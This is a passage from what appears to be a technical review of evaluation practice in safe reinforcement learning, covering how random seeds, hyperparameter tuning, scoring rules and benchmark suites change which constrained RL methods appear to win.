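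The formula gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few seeds, because the standard deviation is then only a rough estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution, a "95 per cent" interval from three seeds contains the true average about 81 per cent of the time, and one from five seeds about 88 per cent. A true 95 per cent interval needs a multiplier of 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five. The error is small by ten seeds. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the normal approximation with ten seeds, so its 99 per cent intervals should contain the true average about 97 per cent of the time.

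The interval for the difference between two methods can exclude zero even if the methods' own intervals overlap. If one method scores 30 ± 4 and another 36 ± 4, the margin for the difference is $\sqrt{4^2+4^2}$, or about 5.7, which is slightly less than the difference of 6.

The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so one or two failed runs do not dominate it. This is useful for returns, but it can hide unsafe agents when the scores are costs. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and eight agents have costs of 20, 20, 22, 22, 24, 24, 90 and 120. The IQM is 23, which is within the limit, although the ordinary mean is about 43 and two agents far exceed the limit.

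### Warnings from general reinforcement learning

Researchers outside safe RL first noticed that random seeds alone can produce an apparent gain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten TRPO agents on the half-cheetah task, changing only the seed. They split the agents into two groups of five, and the two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. This shows that five seeds can mislead, but it doesn't show how often, because it is only one of 126 ways to split the ten runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own.

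Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They drew small sets of these runs at random to see how much a published score could depend on luck. Papers on this benchmark usually reported the median across games from three or five runs, but a reliable median required 50 to 100 runs. On a set of simulated robot tasks, most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat.

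Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM because it needs fewer runs than the median. They calculated its interval with a stratified bootstrap, which redraws the runs at random within each task thousands of times and records how much the overall score varies. With three runs, the intervals were still too narrow. They also warned against everyone using the same fixed seeds, because a result might not hold for other seeds and the chosen ones might favour certain algorithms.

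Safe RL was slow to adopt these methods. As late as October 2023, *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* claimed to be the first work to include statistical uncertainty when testing trained safe RL agents.

### The seed study in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much seeds matter in safe RL. They trained PPO and seven cost-aware methods on the first level of all eight CRAX tasks. They used 20 seeds for each method on each task, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each.

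They then calculated the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the distance from the average to either end, as a percentage of the average. The first three rows of the table show the mean of this percentage over all the methods and tasks, and over return and cost. The last column shows that mean multiplied by √2, which is the margin for the difference between two methods with similar scores and equally wide intervals.

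| Seeds per method | Half-width for one method | Margin for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | about 127% |
| 3 | 40% | 57% |
| 5 | 22% | 31% |
| 10, on the easiest tasks | about 5% | 7% |
| 10, on the hardest tasks | about 30% | 42% |

With five seeds on an average task, a new method would have to beat its rival by about 31 per cent for the result to be clear. With ten seeds, a 10 per cent gain would be convincing on Point Goal or Point Circle, where the intervals are narrow, but not on Point Push, Spider Lift or Walker Pathway.

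Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten in their main experiments. Going from two seeds to five narrowed the measured confidence intervals by about 76 per cent, compared with the 37 per cent expected under the simple formula with a fixed multiplier. Much of this narrowing probably comes from a better estimate of the standard deviation. The small gains after five seeds do not show that five are enough, because halving an interval takes about four times as many runs.

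A small number of seeds can also give false confidence. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

On the hardest tasks, the intervals stayed at about 30 per cent even with 20 seeds because some agents failed to learn anything useful. If a method fails in only one run out of ten, an experiment with three seeds will show no failures 73 per cent of the time.

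The percentages exaggerate the uncertainty when a score is close to zero. FOCOPS had an average return of 0.4 on Spider Lift in the main experiments, so a half-width of 0.4 would be 100 per cent. This may help explain why the average half-width on Spider Lift reached 382 per cent with two seeds.

Safety Gym's original results came from three seeds per task, but Ray and colleagues mostly drew conclusions from averages over many tasks, which vary less. If the 40 per cent margin from CRAX applied to each of their 18 constrained tasks, the overall average would have a margin of about 9 per cent. That would still support their finding that CPO violated the limit far more than the Lagrangian methods, with a normalised violation of 0.593 compared with 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian. On a single task, the 40 per cent margin would be too wide to rank methods with similar results.

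Deep reinforcement learning studies commonly used five or fewer seeds when Agarwal and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021. Some safe RL studies still use five, including Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 FormulaOne comparison.

### How many seeds a gain needs

Researchers can estimate beforehand how many seeds they need. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each method needs about

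$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which is about a different branch of reinforcement learning, applies this kind of calculation to scores with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44 and a gain of 2 points needs 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds.

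Some reported differences in safe RL are far too small to confirm with the number of runs used. On Spoor and colleagues' Circle task, PPO-Lagrangian led the PID version by 1.1, with a standard deviation of about 5. Confirming that lead would take about 325 seeds per method.

Seeds account for only part of the randomness, since rerunning the same code with the same seed can still change a score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore asks researchers to measure the variation and save enough information for others to trace each run, but does not ask for identical reruns.

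### One setting can reverse a ranking

Tuning means choosing a method's settings, such as the size of each update. Tomilin and colleagues took their defaults from Brax, a simulation library whose settings suit walking and running tasks without constraints. They changed one setting at a time on the first level of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, with three seeds for each value.

The first tests covered settings that several methods share. The table shows some of the returns on Point Push after 300 million steps. The average costs in these rows were between 24.2 and 25.9, close to the limit of 25.

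| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip lowered from 0.3 to 0.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 | no such setting |
| Clip lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | no such setting |
| Entropy coefficient raised from 0.005 to 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| Learning rate doubled to 0.001 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |

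The clip setting determines PPO's range for the ratio of new to old action probabilities. A setting of 0.3 gives a range of 0.7 to 1.3, and 0.1 gives 0.9 to 1.1. The smaller range more than doubled the return of all three PPO-based methods and moved them ahead of FOCOPS. The clip setting has nothing to do with safety, so FOCOPS's lead under the defaults was weak evidence about which method handles constraints best.

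FOCOPS also led on the other two tasks, and the same change removed most of its advantage. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian rose from 38.0 to 108.7, compared with 112.9 for FOCOPS. On Point Goal, the three PPO-based methods rose from about 34 to between 37.2 and 37.4, slightly above FOCOPS at 36.8.

FOCOPS could also improve with tuning. In a second set of tests, which lasted 500 million steps and varied each method's own settings, lowering one of its coefficients from 1.5 to 0.5 raised its return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2. That is still below 81, even though FOCOPS had more training. But Tomilin and colleagues never changed two settings together, so the results do not show which method would perform best if all were tuned thoroughly.

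A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same settings, because the choice of settings can unintentionally determine which method performs best. For example, the entropy coefficient controls how strongly training encourages an agent to vary its actions. Raising it to 0.02 more than doubled the returns of the PPO-based methods on Point Push but cut the return of FOCOPS by 42 per cent.

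Tuning affected cost much less than return. For PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS, the average cost on Point Goal and Point Push exceeded 26.5 in only one configuration, where it reached 28.3. Their penalties adapt during training, so bad general settings mostly lower return. P3O was an exception on Reacher Reach, where its cost was 32.2 with default settings and 49.8 with a lower learning rate. Sauté was also an exception because it was sensitive to its budget discount.

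With three seeds per value, some of the changes in return are probably noise. On Reacher Reach, for example, P3O's return was 66.5 with an initial penalty factor of 0.001, 31.4 with the default of 0.01 and 76.5 with 0.1. It would be odd for a tenfold change in either direction to double the return, so the low default result may be due to unlucky seeds. In the main experiments, which used ten seeds and the same number of steps, P3O had a return of 98.6 on this task with its default settings. A different way of measuring the final score may explain part of that gap, but FOCOPS rose only from 120.7 to 149.4 between the same two sets of results.

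The effect of the clip setting on Point Push is much more convincing. In three methods, the return rose each time the setting was lowered, from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.1.

Henderson and colleagues had found similar effects in ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested OpenAI's code for PPO and TRPO on the hopper task. With a small policy network, PPO had a return of 2,790 and TRPO 2,828. With a larger network, PPO's return was only 61, while TRPO's was 2,909.

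In *Safety First*, a student project at Carleton College, Bradie, Haas and colleagues found that results also depend on how much experience an agent collects between updates. They trained agents on the harder Goal task with the Car robot in Safety-Gymnasium. With 1,024 steps between updates, PPO had a return of about 25 and TRPO about 18. With 20,000 steps between updates and nearly the same total training, TRPO had the higher return.

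The Lagrangian versions changed even more. At a cost limit of 100, both had returns below 5 with the short interval. With the long one, PPO-Lagrangian reached about 10 and TRPO-Lagrangian between 10 and 25. This is probably because the short interval of 1,024 steps is only about one episode, so each update depended on a single layout. The students ran most of their early experiments with one seed, so the ranking of PPO and TRPO is uncertain. The benefit of longer intervals is better supported, because it appeared in several methods and, for TRPO, also on a humanoid walking task.

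### What unequal tuning does to a claimed gain

Researchers who propose a method usually know it well and have tried many settings for it, while they may run older methods with defaults from a library. The CRAX results show how much this could matter. Suppose PPO-Lagrangian were the new method and FOCOPS the baseline on Point Push:

| Tuning | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
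| Neither method | 25.3 | 50.3 | FOCOPS has about twice the return |
| PPO-Lagrangian only | 81.2 | 50.3 | PPO-Lagrangian leads by 61% |
| Both methods | 81.2 | 71.2 | PPO-Lagrangian leads by 14% |

The comparison in the last row is approximate because the tuned FOCOPS agents trained for longer. With three seeds, a 14 per cent lead on this task could also be chance. Most of the apparent 61 per cent gain would come from tuning only one of the two algorithms.

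Unequal tuning can create a gain even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a new method and its baseline both have a true mean return of 50, with a standard deviation of 10 between seeds. Researchers run the baseline once with three seeds, then try ten settings for the new method with three seeds each and report the best average. That average will typically be about 59, an apparent improvement of 18 per cent that comes entirely from picking the highest of ten results.

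Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the selection bias, because the new runs had no part in the choice. It doesn't remove the real advantage one method gets from being tuned more than the other. To remove that, researchers need to tune the baseline with a comparable search. Wagner and colleagues did not do this for PPO-Lagrangian when they tested SB-TRPO.

Reporting the best score instead of the final or average one has the same effect as picking the best setting. On the Atari games, a method called CURL seemed better than an older one called DER, but CURL's score came from a procedure that used maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL, and their evidence strongly favoured DER overall.

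Henderson and colleagues recommend tuning a baseline until it at least matches the performance in its original paper. This is a sensible minimum, but it is hard to apply in safe RL because a new suite has no original scores, and scores from an older suite may not be comparable even if the task names match. Researchers can instead report how many hyperparameter configurations they tried for each method, over what ranges and with how many seeds. Giving each method the same number of trials is only roughly fair, because a method with six important hyperparameters is harder to tune than one with two.

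### An example of stronger practice

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares eight methods with ten seeds each. It tests every trained agent in 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 per method on each task. It reports interquartile means with 95 per cent intervals, the share of all episodes that were safe, and the worst violation.

In one task, a simulated vehicle has to stay in its lane while following a winding path that sometimes leaves the lane. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to SAC, was safe in 30.0 per cent of 10,000 episodes. If a single agent had produced all the episodes, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points. But they came from ten agents, whose safety rates had an interquartile mean of 16.7 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 66.7 per cent. Each agent's rate was already measured precisely, so a better estimate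 of how safe the next trained agent is likely to be would require more seeds.

Reporting more than one summary statistic was also useful. In a second task, where a drone flies a loop under a ceiling, CPO was safe in 70.0 per cent of all episodes, but its IQM across seeds was 83.3 per cent. The IQM was higher because it left out the worst agents, which matter most for safety.

Yun and colleagues' method was safe in every test episode on both tasks. On the driving task, its sideways tracking error was 0.53 metres (interval 0.52 to 0.54), compared with 0.52 metres for SAC-Lagrangian. Ten seeds are plenty to establish a safety gap this large. But their method uses a known model of how the vehicle moves and SAC-Lagrangian does not, so the gap does not show that their learning algorithm makes better use of the same information. MPS, which is also designed to guarantee safety, is the fairer comparison.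 Yun and colleagues gave MPS longer to recover from risky states than they gave their own method, and MPS was safe in 97.8 per cent of driving episodes (interval across seeds 97.5 to 98.2).

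## How does the scoring rule decide which method wins?

Return and cost are separate numbers, so researchers need a scoring rule to rank methods on both. Different rules can produce different winners from the same training runs. On one CRAX task, letting agents exceed the cost limit by 1 per cent changes which method comes first. Rules that combine several tasks, or that score training as well as the final policy, can change the order even more.

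### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray and colleagues score a training run on the final policy's average return and average episodic cost, and on the cost rate $\rho_c$, the total cost over training divided by the number of steps.

They call the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Their main argument is that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. They count all cost, not just the part above the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. The rate is also easy to check against the limit, because multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average episodic cost during training.

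They also point out two weaknesses of the cost rate. A run whose cost swings between 0 and 50 has the same rate as one that stays at 25, although the unstable run is clearly worse. A long run can also dilute early accidents. Suppose an agent's cost is 0.1 per step for the first million steps and 0.01 after that. Its cost rate is 0.055 if training stops at 2 million steps and 0.019 if it stops at 10 million. With a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step, the same agent fails in the first case and passes in the second.

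The scoring rule ranks any agent that meets the cost limit above any agent that breaks it. Between two agents that meet the limit, one ranks higher only if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. If each agent is better on one measure, neither ranks above the other.

Rewards differ in scale between tasks, so the protocol divides each score by the result of unconstrained PPO on the same task before averaging:

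$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\,J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the final return and episodic cost, $\bar M_c$ is the normalised violation, and ε, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero.

Over Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, CPO had a normalised return of 0.784, against 0.331 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.24 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO would win on return alone, but its violation of 0.593 puts it last of the three. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian had violations of 0.018 and 0.026, which are close enough to zero to count as safe if noise explains them. Neither dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return but also the higher normalised cost rate, 0.265 against 0.245.

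The maximum in the violation formula stops a very safe run from cancelling out an unsafe one. As a result, a method whose true cost is exactly at the limit will almost always show some violation, because only runs above the limit count. This is why Ray and colleagues ask for an average violation within noise of zero.

Normalising against PPO distorts scores when PPO itself meets the cost limit, as it did on the easiest Humanoid Height task in CRAX. Another method with a cost of 26 there would get a normalised violation of one million, which would outweigh its results on every other task. A weak PPO result also inflates other methods' normalised returns. On the second level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned 73.3 and PPO earned 30.0, so FOCOPS would score 2.44 on a scale where 1 is meant to represent performance without constraints.

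### A difference of 0.2

Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. The table ranks five constrained methods under this rule on the first level of Point Goal, then again with a 1 per cent tolerance, which raises the cut-off to 25.25.

| Method | Return | Cost | Rank, strict limit | Rank, 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | unsafe | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 1 | 2 |
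| PID multiplier | 34.0 | 24.9 | 2 | 3 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | unsafe | 4 |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 | 3 | 5 |

FOCOPS loses first place because its cost is 0.2 higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. The confidence interval on this task was about ±5 per cent of the score. For a cost of 25, that would be about ±1.25, six times the gap. The 5 per cent figure averages return and cost, so the interval for cost alone may be narrower, but other experiments in the same paper also suggest that 0.2 is too small to matter. With the same settings and three seeds, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 after 300 million steps and PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 23.8. FOCOPS would have won there even under the strict limit.

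A strict cut-off especially disadvantages methods designed to use the whole cost budget. If a method's true average cost is exactly 25, noise will put its measured cost above the limit about half the time. With an interval of ±1.25, its true average would have to be about 24 to pass 95 per cent of the time. Some apparent improvements in safety may therefore reflect only a slightly larger margin below the limit.

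A tolerance moves the cut-off but does not remove it. Researchers could instead fail a method only when its whole confidence interval lies above the limit, but this would favour methods with noisy results or few seeds. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit would penalise those methods, which seems better when a violation would be dangerous. For comparing algorithms in simulation, it may be enough to report that FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian are equally close to the limit and that FOCOPS gets about 8 per cent more reward.

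### Scoring all of training

Two methods can end training with similar policies after very different amounts of unsafe behaviour. Stooke and colleagues define the ideal constraint as a limit on every policy during training, which is stricter than a limit on the final policy or on the average over training. They also accept that practical settings often allow some violation in exchange for reward.

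Tomilin and colleagues measure how far training falls short of this ideal. Their cumulative violation is

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the agent's episodic cost after $t$ training steps and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by an average of half the budget.

This measure catches the oscillation that the cost rate misses, but it ignores differences between agents that stay under the limit. Three imaginary runs with 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 show the difference:

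| Episodic cost during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0.025 | 0 |
| 50 for half of training, 0 for the other half | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 5 throughout | 0.005 | 0 |

The second CRAX measure, reward efficiency, is the average return over training divided by the best final return of any constrained method on the task. A method that learns early therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same return only at the end. The score also depends on which methods are compared, because a new constrained method with a higher final return would raise the divisor and lower every other method's score.

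On the easiest CRAX tasks, P3O had the highest average efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID version. But P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method broke the limit, except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess over the limit was larger than the limit itself, even though its final cost was only 19.3. P3O's speed might make it a reasonable choice for training in simulation, but its violations are a good reason to avoid it when training on a real robot.

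The PID version was designed to reduce cumulative violation, and it had a lower total than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method broke the limit. A table of final scores would not show this difference.

The OmniSafe library's documentation describes P3O in almost the opposite way, as relatively conservative, because its cost fluctuated less than PPO-Lagrangian's in tests on four tasks with five seeds. OmniSafe's criteria for safety are the largest violations and how often costs stay under the limit. The disagreement may have little to do with the measure, though, because the OmniSafe runs lasted 10 million steps instead of 500 million and used different code and tasks.

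Its graphs also leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is a strange choice for a measure of extremes. Suppose 990 episodes have a cost of 20 and ten have a cost of 200. The mean is 21.8 and the standard deviation is about 18, so the filter would remove all ten dangerous episodes.

Researchers also have to decide which policy to test at the end. Yun and colleagues save policies during training, test each on ten episodes, and use the results to choose one policy per seed for the 1,000-episode test. This can make a method with oscillating costs look better than it is, because they can pick a policy saved when its costs were low. The large final test limits how much a lucky set of ten episodes can affect the reported score, though.

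### Long violations and scattered ones

Total cost treats eight unsafe steps in a row the same as eight separate ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that long violations are more harmful and teach the agent less about where the safe boundary lies. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each batch $D$ of training episodes, they calculate

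$$m_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{k_\tau}{\ell_\tau},$$

where $k_\tau$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode τ and $\ell_\tau$ is the episode's length. They then average $m_D$ over many batches, separately for each third of training. To focus on the worst behaviour, they can also average only the highest values.

They tested it on Circle2D, a simple task where the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is unsafe. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. The table shows results for three methods on the hardest level, averaged over three seeds. WCSAC is an off-policy method that constrains the average cost of the worst outcomes.

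| Measure | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EMCC, middle third of training | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third of training | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Final cost | 9.00 | 8.28 | 0.01 |
| Final return | −4.41 | −19.22 | −15.40 |

CPO and WCSAC tie on cost rate, but CPO's violations were much shorter, so Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. Batch size does not explain the difference. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, and taking the maximum over more episodes should make CPO's violations look longer. However, CPO's final policy exceeded the cost limit, while WCSAC's incurred almost no cost.

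EMCC can be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training because it had learned to drive through the unsafe region by the shortest route. Nine unsafe steps out of 50 give a value of 0.18, close to the 0.19 in the table. The researchers acknowledge this problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

The measures also ranked the two methods differently on Safety-Gymnasium's Point Circle task. SAC-Lagrangian had about twice TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate (0.33 against 0.17) and a higher final cost (182 against 75). But its EMCC was lower in every third of training, and its violations, though more numerous, were more broken up.

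Whether that is better depends on the danger. A motor may survive many short periods of overheating but not a single long one, so EMCC is useful there. Several separate collisions with a person could be worse than one long contact, and in that case EMCC could give the wrong ranking.

### Combining several tasks

A paper that tests five methods on eight tasks usually needs an overall comparison. The next table compares the final results from the easiest level of CRAX under several scoring rules. The last two rows apply Safety Gym's formulas to each method's average result for each task, rather than to individual runs.

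| Measure over eight tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | P3O | FOCOPS | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks won | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tasks within the limit | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Average cost | 17.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 18.0 |
| Average normalised return | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Average normalised violation | 0.002 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.047 | below 0.001 |

FOCOPS has the lowest average cost but the highest average violation. Its average cost of 15.5 is well within the limit of 25, but its cost on Point Circle was 32.5. Very low costs on other tasks bring the average down, and some of them came with little return. On Spider Lift, for example, its cost was 1.6 but its return was only 0.4, compared with 16.6 for P3O. Averaging raw costs lets a low cost on one task offset a violation on another, even if the method kept the cost low by doing nothing. The clipped violation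 formula prevents this because it measures the excess on each task before averaging.

P3O has the highest average return of the five, but it meets the strict limit on the fewest tasks. The PID version meets the limit on all eight tasks and wins none. Under Pareto dominance, one method beats another if it is at least as good on both average return and violation and better on one. This rules out FOCOPS and CRPO but leaves the other three unranked. Leaving them unranked seems fairer than forcing an order, although a user still won't know which method to choose.

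Counting wins gives a clear order but ignores the size of each win. P3O won the hardest level of Spider Lift with a return of 0.1, while the other methods that met the limit had returns of 0.0. None of them had learned to walk usefully. That win counts as much as FOCOPS's win on the hardest level of Point Push, where FOCOPS earned 40.8 and the next-best method that met the limit earned 5.9.

Win counts also depend on the cut-off. Across all 24 combinations of task and level, P3O had eight wins, FOCOPS six and CRPO three. With a tolerance of 21 per cent, CRPO would have seven wins, while P3O and FOCOPS would have six each. That tolerance is generous, but the confidence intervals on the hardest tasks were wider.

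The share of tasks within the limit has a different flaw, since an agent can stay within the limit on many tasks by standing still. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest share over the 24 tasks, 96 per cent, but only two wins. It exceeded the limit on one task, with a cost of 25.3.

Ramanujam and colleagues combine Pareto comparisons with a weighted score. For each SafeOR-Gym task, they keep the methods that no other method beats on both reward and violation. They then calculate

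$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C$$

for 101 values of α between 0 and 1, where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are the reward and violation rescaled to between 0 and 1. The best method is the one that leads over the widest range of α, so the researchers do not have to pick a single weight.

TRPO-Lagrangian came first on all three measures. It met the limit on five tasks, was Pareto-efficient on seven and was among the best on three. The order of the other methods depended on the measure. CPO met the limit on four tasks but was Pareto-efficient on only one and among the best on none. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on only two tasks but was Pareto-efficient on four and among the best on two. It must therefore have been Pareto-efficient on at least two tasks where it broke the limit, which Safety Gym's rule would have counted as failures.

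Ramanujam and colleagues warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and favour methods with high rewards. Suppose method A has a reward of 80 and no violation, B has a reward of 100 and a violation of 50, and C has no reward and a violation of 100. At α = 0.5, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.25. If C's violation were 1,000 instead, B's rescaled violation would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and its score would rise to 0.475, putting it ahead of A even though only C's result had changed.

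### Rare severe episodes and unlucky seeds

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have some episodes with very high costs, as TRPO-Lagrangian did on the wheeled robot in *Saute RL*. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) therefore also measure the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. For a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10, the mean is 10 and the CVaR is 100.

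They tested standard methods on Safety-Gymnasium with 100 episodes per trained policy. These are some of their results for the first level of Point Goal, with a limit of 25:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

Of the four methods, only CPO has a mean cost under the limit, so Safety Gym's rule ranks it first. But CPO's worst episodes had higher costs than those of TRPO-Lagrangian, which also earned almost nine times CPO's return. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian had similar mean costs, but the costs of their worst episodes differed by 95 units.

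The worst tenth of episodes can contribute nearly all the cost. On the first level of Point Push, Tetteh and Fleming's method had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204 for the worst 10 per cent of episodes. Those episodes contributed a tenth of 204, or 20.4, to the mean, so apart from rounding, the other episodes had no cost. Because cost is never negative, this CVaR can be at most ten times the mean. A mean of 2.5 or less would therefore guarantee a CVaR of at most 25, but few published results are that low.

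Each of these estimates depends on only ten bad episodes per policy, and most of the averages cover three seeds, so small differences in CVaR are unreliable. The large gap between the mean and the tail is more reliable, since it appeared for every method and navigation task tested.

Some researchers instead score each episode separately, as Wagner and colleagues do with their share of cost-free episodes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the training episodes that reach the goal without breaking a constraint, so an agent that stands still scores zero. This "safe goal count" should remain comparable when a change to the task alters the size of the reward. However, it excludes unsafe episodes without further penalty, so an agent with 600 safe successes and 400 unsafe ones would beat one with 500 safe successes and no unsafe ones.

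Averaging over seeds can hide a bad policy, just as averaging over episodes hides a bad episode. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR averaged 18 on the hopper's Velocity task and 15 on the ant's, both under the limit of 25, but at least one of the three trained agents on each task exceeded the limit. Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe only if every seed passes. This rule is sensible for three seeds but gets harder to satisfy as researchers add more. Yun and colleagues report the worst seed's safety rate alongside the average instead of giving a single pass or fail.

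## Do algorithm rankings transfer between suites?

Algorithm rankings mostly do not transfer between suites. Unconstrained agents break the cost limit on nearly every suite, and keeping to the limit usually lowers return, but the order of the constrained methods often changes between sets of tasks. The order is more stable between similar tasks, such as reaching goals and pushing boxes, than between driving robots and walking ones. Few studies isolate the effect of the suite, because switching suites usually means changing the code and settings too.

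### Comparing two rankings

Rank transfer is the extent to which the order of methods on one suite holds on another. Kendall's τ measures it by taking the methods two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same method is ahead on both suites, and discordant if the two methods swap places. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $n$ methods,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical orders give a τ of 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. A tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant.

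Suppose one suite ranks three methods A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. Both suites rank A and B above C but order A and B differently. Two pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

With so few methods, τ is weak evidence. Three methods have six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings have a one-in-six chance of matching exactly. With five methods, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With eight, τ must be at least 0.64 or at most −0.64. τ also ignores the size of the gaps between methods, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 10. The values of τ below were calculated for this reference from published averages.

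### How CPO lost its lead

The best-known reversal concerns CPO. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes the original 2017 experiments on the Circle and Gather tasks, with five seeds for the point robot and ten for the others. CPO was compared with a Lagrangian method that used the same TRPO-style updates, so the two differed mainly in how they set the penalty. CPO held the cost close to the limit on all five tasks. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit eventually but broke it during training. On Ant-Circle, for example, it was roughly safe until the ant learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then the cost spiked.

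Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite across Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks. CPO earned a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian, but its normalised constraint violation was 0.593, compared with 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO's normalised cost rate over all of training was also more than twice as high, so the reversal was not limited to the final policies. With the Doggo robot, CPO exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

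Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's estimates. They infer, but do not directly test, that the estimates fail more often because Safety Gym's tasks are harder than those in the 2017 paper. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the same explanation for poor constraint satisfaction but cite Ray and colleagues for it, so the two papers do not support it independently.

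Another possible cause is that Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping, which was part of the original method. In the 2017 experiments, a small neural network estimated the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The researchers added this probability to the cost, so the agent incurred some cost before it reached the danger. All the 2017 tasks except Point-Gather used shaping, and their published cost curves show the shaped cost. But Achiam also ran CPO without shaping on the two ant tasks, and it still nearly met the limit. The omission may have hurt CPO in Safety Gym, but it probably doesn't explain a violation of 0.593.

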